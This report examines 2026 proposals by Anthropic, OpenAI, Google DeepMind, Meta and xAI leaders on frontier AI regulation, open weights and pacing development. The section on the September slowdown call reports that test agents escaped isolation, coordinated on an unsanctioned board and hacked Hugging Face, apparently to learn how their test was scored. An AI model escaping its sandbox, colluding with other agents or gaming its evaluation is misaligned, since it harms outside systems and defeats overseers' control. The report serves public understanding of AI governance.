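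The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own strongest proposals, and even then only for the functions Congress took over. California could keep enforcing its transparency law for frontier models under Anthropic's framework, but not under OpenAI's.

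### A model that fails a test two weeks before launch

Suppose a lab is two weeks from releasing a model when outside testers find that the model's safeguards do not reliably stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. The lab has promised the model to customers, a competitor is about to release its own, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

**Under Amodei's plan**, the government should stop the launch of a model that fails a safety test. His essay compares such a model to an unsafe aeroplane. But Anthropic's framework might not give the agency time to stop it. Developers must publish test results when they release a model and report safety incidents within 15 days, but a failed test does not meet the framework's definition of an incident. The agency might therefore not learn of the failure until launch day. Its power over catastrophic risk also applies to models "as deployed",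 so after launch it could seek a fine or restrictions on the model. The lab would probably have broken its own safety framework too. Anthropic suggests emergency measures for "imminent catastrophic risks", but does not specify whether an unreleased model would count.

**Under Hassabis's plan**, the Standards Body could have had the model for sixteen days by then. During the voluntary stage, it could warn the lab and perhaps embarrass it, but the lab could still launch. Once the plan became mandatory, the lab could not sell the model in the United States until the model passed. Hassabis did not specify who would enforce this, how soon the lab could try again or whether it could appeal. His rule covers only the American market, so the lab might launch in Europe on schedule, and if it published the weights there, Americans could download them the same day.

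**Under OpenAI's blueprint**, CAISI would recommend better safeguards, but the lab could release the model anyway if it published the findings and explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail in their safety duties. A lab that knowingly released a model with broken safeguards might therefore be penalised afterwards, but OpenAI did not specify a penalty. Federal agencies could not use models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, but this model would have undergone one, and OpenAI did not say that it must also have passed.

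Altman's international forum might put more pressure on the lab if it could shut the lab out of members' markets. That would work in time only if the members already had a procedure for acting within two weeks, and neither SiliconANGLE nor Axios reported one.

Most labs would probably postpone the launch in this case even without a law, because the bad publicity alone could ruin them. The plans matter more for a lab that thinks the test was wrong or that a delay would put it out of business. None of the three plans makes clear whether that lab could keep using the failed model internally, including to help build the next one.

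### What reporters called convergence

In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* ran the headline "AI godfathers converge on regulations" and said that the three men had reached "the same diagnosis and remarkably similar prescriptions". All three did want outside testing, name cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks, and focus on a small number of very capable models. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly praised Hassabis's plan.

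Under the words "Where they disagree", the column also reported that the three mainly disagreed over whether the government should be "the sole final referee". It described each plan in a sentence. Someone who read the whole column, and not just the headline, would get a roughly correct idea of the dispute.

Some of its details were wrong or incomplete:

- It described Amodei's agency as able to block a model immediately, "from Day 1", when Anthropic had said that lawmakers could begin with something lighter.
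- It said that all three wanted the United States, not "a fragmented patchwork of states", to set the terms. Anthropic's framework would leave states free to legislate until a strong federal law existed.
- It said that all three proposed bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. That is true of Altman's forum, but the column never mentioned OpenAI's blueprint, which refuses CAISI that power.

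The last of these understated the gap. The column suggests that Altman and Amodei wanted different kinds of regulator, but the blueprint suggests that OpenAI did not want any American regulator to be able to stop a release.

The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* relied on the Axios column but mentioned the disagreement earlier, saying in its introduction that the three "split on how much power Washington should hold". It added that Amodei had "also urged a coordinated pause on frontier AI", but his June essay doesn't call for one. The essay proposes stopping the release of a model if that model is dangerous. The best account of the difference came from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, whose *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* comments on each provision of OpenAI's blueprint. It pointed out that Anthropic had given "a sharply different answer"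 on whether the government could block a deployment.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies seldom ask for strict rules unless they expect to comply with them more easily than their competitors, as the Axios column pointed out about the July plans. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and lobbyists that a complicated approval process would require, while a start-up would have to hire them. Amodei had also written that Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its own proposals.

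David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, developed the argument over the autumn. In October he attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he returned to the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which would cover models far behind the frontier. Leading models use about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

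In an argument that VandeHei and Allen quoted, he then said that audits, risk reports and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", most easily if they sell only one family of models. Such a lab pays for one set of tests and spreads the cost over all its customers. Businesses, however, are building many small models, each for a particular job. If each one needed its own tests, the tests could cost more than the model earned, and those businesses would go back to renting a general model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

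The second condition in Anthropic's June framework partly answers Sacks's concern about small developers. A start-up that trained a model with 10^25 FLOPs would be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's argument mentions only the computing threshold. If the bill he was criticising left out the second condition, he had found a serious fault, but if the bill kept it, most of the small developers he worried about would be exempt.

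Even with the exemption, compliance would take a larger share of revenue from the smaller companies above the line. If it cost $20 million a year, a developer with AI revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of that revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year, would spend 0.03%. The framework does not specify whether a large company that adapts someone else's model must count the computing power used for the original. If it must, many of the custom models Sacks described could cross the first threshold, although the rules would apply only if their makers also met the second.

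Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the threshold is for. Sacks uses it to mark the frontier, which moves up each year. Anthropic uses it to mark the point at which a model might be dangerous, and expects the computing power needed to reach that point to fall. A model a hundred times smaller than the best one may not be competitive but could still help a terrorist. VandeHei and Allen made a similar reply, noting that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. But this argument is an awkward defence of Anthropic's framework, because the exemption that protects start-ups also leaves their models untested. Hassabis's benchmarks would handle such models better because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how much its developer earns.

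Other critics accept the need for rules but object to who is writing them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was necessary, but argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This concern applies most to Hassabis's plan, in which the labs would provide most of the money and, at first, help develop the tests. Hassabis also proposed independent board members and, later, secret tests that the labs could not train for. These would help, but a body that depends on a few companies for money may still hesitate to fail their models. Anthropic's suggestion of a pooled fund and random assignment addresses this problem more directly.

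Mensch's version of the complaint was about countries. He told Politico that "we still need to be very wary" because American companies could use their ownership and enforcement of the standards to become unassailable abroad. Mistral competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. But the US-led bodies that Altman and Hassabis proposed would give him reason to worry even if every standard were sensible. *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, from the think tank Brookings, was more hopeful. It recommended that governments accept the companies' offer with material changes, and cited the body that the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering.

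The record of state laws gives the critics some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. OpenAI's blueprint would make those same laws the foundation of federal policy. That could be capture, or legislators may prefer requirements already shown to be workable. The power to block a release is harder to explain as capture, because it would first affect the companies with the most capable models. So is Anthropic's request for fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

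Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that, instead of an approval process, Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a model could sue its maker. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Liability costs a careful start-up little until something goes wrong, and it creates no regulator that the big labs could capture. It works well for harms a company can afford to pay for. But a pandemic could cost more than any lab is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the lab too little, and the victims could not recover most of their losses. Liability and testing can coexist. Anthropic's framework would preserve people's right to sue even when a developer had complied with every federal rule, and OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection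 from liability.

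## Whether to release model weights: the statements of summer 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 framework did not specify how its rules would apply to open-weight models. By the end of July Amodei had to take a position, because a Chinese company was publishing the weights of a model close to the American frontier. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot promised to put the weights online by 27 July.

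Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Within two weeks, most of the American lab leaders had taken a public position on open weights, and some reports sorted them into supporters and opponents of open source.

### What publishing weights does

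A hospital that has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. It can also train the model further for its own needs, and no supplier can later raise the price or end the hospital's access.

The same freedom lets someone train away a model's safeguards. The developer cannot see who is using the weights or take them back. In July 2025, Altman delayed OpenAI's open model for more safety tests because, he wrote in a post, "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (reprinted in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO*, 2025).

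People call at least four different things "open":

- Weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's on 27 July, with a technical report and some of its training software, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
- Code. xAI published the code of a Grok programming tool, which the programmer Willison (2026) explored on his blog. That code does not include the weights of the model behind the tool.
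- Training data. Companies rarely publish this. People who download Meta's latest open model don't get "all the ingredients that went into making it", as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* explained.
- Access through a company's service. Anyone can sign up for a chatbot, but the company can monitor its users, change the model or withdraw it.

The June order against Anthropic's newest models showed the company's customers how suddenly they could lose access. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such an order could not have taken away a model already on a customer's own computers.

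Published weights are not equally useful to everyone, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which need 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. That is as much memory as almost ninety 16-gigabyte laptops have. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 15 gigabytes and can run on one good personal computer.

### The industry letter of 24 July

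Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open models. More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories argued from the history of open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect and fix it. They added that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They admitted that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They concluded that policymakers should avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

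That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, as Axios noted in *AI's manifesto war*. This supported part of the argument, because the models were closed and keeping their weights private had not stopped them from doing damage.

The comparison with software is weaker when a model's capabilities are dangerous. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it because they want the program to be safe. If someone finds that an open model can help design a virus, the developer can publish a safer version, but a terrorist will keep the old one.

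One of the signatories also provided a counterexample to the claim that open weights strengthen competition. In October 2022 Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a small open model soon. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, quoted in Willison 2026). A rich company that gives a model away helps the businesses that use it, but it can also ruin the market for a start-up that hoped to sell one.

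### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Anthropic's absence from the letter led critics, including David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on the day Moonshot released its weights. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His argument for testing runs roughly as follows:

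1. A sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, or could have serious faults in its own goals.
2. Open weights may increase that risk, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.
3. Defence may be much slower than attack. A model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well.
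4. Nobody should assume in advance that a given model is safe or dangerous.

He concluded that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to go through safety testing before release. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei called this his secondary concern. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He wrote that this danger didn't depend on whether the weights were open, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. He repeated his call for chip controls to counter this threat and asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training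 one model on the outputs of another, which takes much less computing power than starting from scratch.

Kimi K3 is the strongest counterexample to Amodei's plan for testing, because an American law could not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing the model's weights. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought agreement might be possible on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too. Without such an agreement, mandatory tests would delay American open models while Chinese ones could still be downloaded.

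A rule that treats open and closed models equally would be harder for open models to meet. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can filter requests and ban suspicious users, but the developer of an open model has to make it safe even when someone tries to remove its safeguards. Amodei mentioned promising research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio, but until such methods work, open models would probably fail more often. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called his position defensible in principle but noted that it suits a well-funded lab.

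### Zuckerberg's statement of 28 July

The next day Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, made the case for wide access in the Wall Street Journal. He expanded it on 10 August into Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. It contains most of the same argument at greater length:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone.
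2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy.
3. They can do this only if they all have powerful AI. One litigant with a superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now.

Zuckerberg concluded that labs should distribute "personal superintelligence" to everyone and that governments should be sceptical of proposals to centralise it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks".

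Biology is the hardest case for this argument. A good lawyer can answer an opponent's points before a judge, but someone who releases a virus does not have to defeat anyone else's AI first. Zuckerberg recognised in the newspaper article that biological risk was different, and the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) deserves credit for reporting this. In the longer essay he proposed controlling harmful materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and adjusting the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

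Controls on materials would help even after a dangerous model was public. But waiting for harmful examples works best when a maker can recall its product. By the time someone used an open model to cause an outbreak, copies could be on thousands of computers, and changing strategy would not remove them.

Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on computing power as well as access to AI. He acknowledged that a self-improving AI on a fraction of the world's chips might outstrip "everyone else combined". Publishing weights would not prevent that. He wanted Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to keep most of it working on individuals' goals, but that would leave a few companies in charge of the data centres.

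Much of Zuckerberg's plan is to offer access through a service. Meta would run personal agents for billions of people, offering a basic level for free and auctioning extra computing power. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him that open source was important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

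Zuckerberg offered two limits on his own power. Agents would have a private mode that even Meta could not read, and Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board, which weakens the second limit.

He also argued that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so mass adoption would show that companies had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people give it. But people often trust products whose faults they can't see. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that Meta's model had recently hacked another company, and asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable.

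### Which danger is greater

Zuckerberg's best reply is that concentrated power can be irreversible too. If one lab or government reached superintelligence first and kept it, the rest of the world might never catch up, whereas society has recovered from the misuse of many technologies. Amodei cannot easily dismiss this, since his own main fear is permanent dominance by an authoritarian state. Both men worry about concentrated power, but Zuckerberg's concern covers a few labs and governments, including America's, while Amodei's July statement focuses on Beijing.

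Whether labs should release weights probably depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, wide access helps defenders find and fix the weaknesses that attackers look for. Zuckerberg cited the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, which he said had relied on open models to patch its systems after a recent breach. The case for testing first is stronger in biology, because a population can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched, and a lab can't take weights back once it has published them. If tests show that the weights are safe, the lab can still publish them later.

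On policy the two men were closer than their language suggests. Both opposed a ban on Chinese open models and both wanted to keep export controls on chips. They disagreed about two other things:

- Testing. Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release. Zuckerberg wanted labs to give the government unfinished versions of their models so that it could fix weaknesses early, without "a rigid process and review timeline". He warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger America's lead.
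- Distillation. Amodei wanted policies to deter industrial-scale operations. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The industry letter, which Meta signed, fell between them, defending distillation in general but accepting targeted measures against unlawful copying.

A lawmaker who followed Amodei would write different rules on both points from one who followed Zuckerberg, so the disagreement is substantive.

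### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Axios wrote in its survey of the summer's manifestos that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". OpenAI had signed the letter but sold closed models, and he wanted governments to have the tools to slow development if they needed to. His colleague Brockman told Forlini and other journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a post quoted by Scientific American that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

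Altman didn't set out a full argument about weights that summer, but his statements and OpenAI's releases suggest one. People should have broad access to AI, and governments should not trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", a tendency he criticised on a podcast in August. But nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, so a lab should publish some models after careful testing, offer its strongest ones only as a service, and leave the power to slow everyone down with elected governments.

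OpenAI's caution limits only its own releases. If Moonshot publishes a model that is nearly as capable a few months later, OpenAI will have given the world those few months to prepare. That delay may be valuable, but it will not contain the danger permanently.

Hassabis had raised the problem before Kimi K3 appeared. In an interview with Axios (2025), he called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source" because openness speeds up progress, but asked how to stop bad actors from repurposing general technology. In July 2026 he told Axios that within 18 months the cyber capabilities of current models, along with more serious biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models "beyond any government's control". He stressed that the labs' future closed models would be dangerous as well. The standards body he proposed would therefore test open frontier models too, but exempt weaker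 ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

That exemption could undermine his purpose. By January 2028, many ordinary open models may be as good at hacking as a frontier model was in July 2026. If the testing body has raised its threshold to keep up with the best models, those ordinary models will be exempt, even though hackers can still use them. The plan protects against the danger he described only if the body bases the threshold on how dangerous a model is rather than on how it compares with the newest models.

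Musk has explained his position less. xAI's practice implies that a company should publish the weights of each generation once a newer one has replaced it, because the old model earns little and other people can still use it. This policy bases release on a model's age rather than its risk, so it is safe only while the previous generation is harmless. If models improve fast enough, last year's model could also be dangerous.

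### What the companies have released

| Company | Weights published since 2023 | Kept private | Delays and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | None by late August 2026 | All Claude models | None promised |
| **Google** | Gemma, a smaller family | Gemini | None in the July exchange |
| **Meta** | Llama; Muse Glimmer in August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 at its launch | Promised weights for a version of Spark 1.2 within weeks |
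| **OpenAI** | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 | Its leading GPT models | Delayed the open release twice in summer 2025 |
| **xAI** | Grok 1 in 2024; Grok 2.5 in August 2025 | Newer Grok models | Promised Grok 3 for about February 2026 |

Of the labs, Google has acted most consistently with its leader's position, since it releases small models and withholds its strongest ones, as Hassabis advocates. Anthropic has acted least consistently with what Amodei says. If harmless open models are a public good, Anthropic could release one, but TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* noted in August that it had not.

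Musk has promised to release more than xAI has released. xAI published Grok 2.5 under a licence that restricts commercial use, and Musk pledged to release Grok 3 in six months, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. In February 2026, when Grok 3 was due, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open it. TechBriefly (2026) wrote that this "fulfills a pledge", although he had only repeated the pledge. About a year after the original promise, Reddit users were complaining that Grok 3 was still unavailable, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. A summary of a forum thread is weak evidence, but it is consistent with xAI's slow record.

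Meta has changed course twice. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued in a manifesto, quoted by TIME, that open source would ensure that "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". A year later he wrote that, because of the risks of superintelligence, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta then launched its Muse Spark models with closed weights. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, and promised to open a version of the more powerful Spark 1.2. It had released Spark 1.2 as a closed model five days earlier, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

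Zuckerberg said Meta could resume releasing "some" open models now that its new AI division was running. That may be true, but Meta's interests had also changed. It had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and free models could win back developers. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that his policy requests would also benefit Meta, since legal protection for distillation would let it train on the output of its rivals' models.

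The same suspicion applies to nearly everyone in the dispute. Forlini noted that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and that software companies want cheap models to build on. Anthropic sells access to closed models. But commercial interests don't explain every position. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed the letter. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, though he acknowledged that it would protect American labs from competition.

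### Why DeepSeek publishes its models

American rules for open models depend partly on what Chinese developers do. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, explained his reasons for releasing model weights in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*.

Liang said that when a technology is changing quickly, secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. In his view, a company's lasting advantage is therefore its staff and what they have learned. He said that a company loses nothing by publishing, that its researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that it earns respect. He also wanted China to contribute to basic research after years of relying on other countries' inventions, and hoped other firms would build products on DeepSeek's models. Asked whether DeepSeek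 would eventually close its models, as OpenAI had, he said, "We will not change to closed source."

He has kept to that. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 in early 2025 under a licence that lets companies run them without paying. The company earns money mainly from business customers who pay to use the models on its own servers.

In 2024 Liang also said he had no short-term plans to raise money, but in May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, raising 50 billion yuan, with Liang contributing 40% himself. That figure comes from Momentum Works, which also published part of a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors. In the transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, he said the company had to think about survival, so investors may yet test his commitment to openness.

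Publishing model weights has no downside only if one ignores harm to other people. ChinaTalk observed that nobody raised the dangers of AGI in the four-hour investor meeting. Liang's argument therefore does not address Amodei's concern about biological attacks, and Liang has not said whether he would withhold a model that failed a safety test.

Liang unintentionally supports Amodei's case on chips. He told his interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

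### Reports that made it for or against open source

Headlines about the industry letter presented the list of signatures as a list of beliefs. Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show* treated the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that the industry was split "along a clear, structural fault line". OpenAI signed within days. Readers can infer little from its late signature about which models it would publish, and even less from Anthropic's refusal, because Amodei agreed with much of the letter.

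TechRadar went further in August and wrote that Altman's belief in liberty and open models put him "in direct opposition" to Amodei. As evidence, it cited Amodei's warning about the dangers of Mythos, a closed model made by his own company. Both men keep their best models closed. TechRadar also wrote that Altman thought governments should not regulate AI, but OpenAI had asked in June for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models.

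Other mistakes came from confusing different kinds of openness. Meta had promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, but Chan and Ortutay wrote that it would give developers "a way" to "access" the model, which sounds like a paid service. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Spark "will remain closed". That could still be right if the version Meta opens differs from the one it sells, but readers would not have learned of the promise. Axios reported the promise correctly, but then called Glimmer and Spark 1.2 the largest American open-source models, though Glimmer is about a ninth of the size of Grok 2.5.

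The best short report was Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It listed his three proposals and explained that he wanted to regulate chips, distillation and testing instead of banning open models. Axios' later survey of the manifestos described "competing theories of danger" rather than two camps. However, it left out Amodei's main fear, which was about authoritarian states, not the spread of open weights.

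The leaders caused some of the confusion themselves. In his newspaper article, Zuckerberg attacked the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", which the blogger Reece (2026) took as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. If Zuckerberg meant Amodei, he misdescribed him, since Amodei had asked for tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models and had opposed a ban that would have protected them. The charge fits Amodei's chip policy better, which is meant to keep the most powerful AI out of rivals' hands, but Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips.

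## The call to slow down, 12 September 2026

At 10 a.m. US Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking frontier labs to slow down. By 7 p.m., Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all replied with approval. Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that "the four biggest AI labs" had put aside years of feuds "to endorse a slower development pace for their models".

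The lab heads did agree that day, but less than this suggests. Only Amodei and Altman promised to do anything. They promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, which does not by itself slow a lab down.

### From June to early September

Anthropic had published its reasons for worry in June, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. People still chose which problems to work on. If Claude learned to do that too, AI systems could design their own successors, and small faults might grow from one model to the next until people lost control.

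Favaro and Clark thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Each would need proof that the others had stopped, which is hard to get because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Someone would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause. One lab could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

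In late July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and Amodei was one of them. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", so they were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. By 19 September the petition had 1,386 signatories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented there that the problem was real but that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

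The same month, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents escaped the test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model.

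Calls to slow down came from OpenAI before Amodei made his. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Pachocki on 6 September as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki added, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

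### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also did not treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. By this argument, other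 labs could not assume that their own safeguards would have stopped the agents.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expected progress to "still seem fast". Outside evaluators would confirm that companies had spent enough time on safety.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

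1. Embedded evaluators. Each lab takes in a team from an outside body such as METR, which checks that the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as finished models. At Anthropic the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
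2. Coordination among democracies. Labs agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Constantin pointed out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

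Anthropic committed to the first step, placing evaluators inside the lab, without waiting for other labs. Evaluators could check whether a lab had kept a later promise to slow down, but a lab could host them and still train at full speed. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the measures matched the danger and recalled Anthropic's argument in June that a lab pausing alone would achieve little. That argument explains why Anthropic accepted inspection on its own but waited for other labs before committing to slow down.

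Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quoted, that any slowdown by democracies without China "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries. If democracies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The American lead may be too short to allow the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. If American labs are nine months ahead and Chinese labs keep going at their present speed, the Americans can delay reaching any given level of capability by at most nine months before a Chinese lab gets there first. To get the time he wants, Amodei would need either a longer lead, which is one purpose of the chip controls he supports, or an agreement with China. The agreement is his third step and the hardest, but the plan may depend on it.

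### What the replies promised

| | Position on 12 September | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Labs must slow the rate at which capabilities improve | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | How much Anthropic would slow down, and whether it would do so alone |
| **Musk** | "Dario is right" | None | Whether he meant the danger, the plan or both |
| **Altman** | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI | Who they would be, when they would start, and how much OpenAI would slow down |
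| **Hassabis** | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | None | Which details "need working through", and what Google would do |

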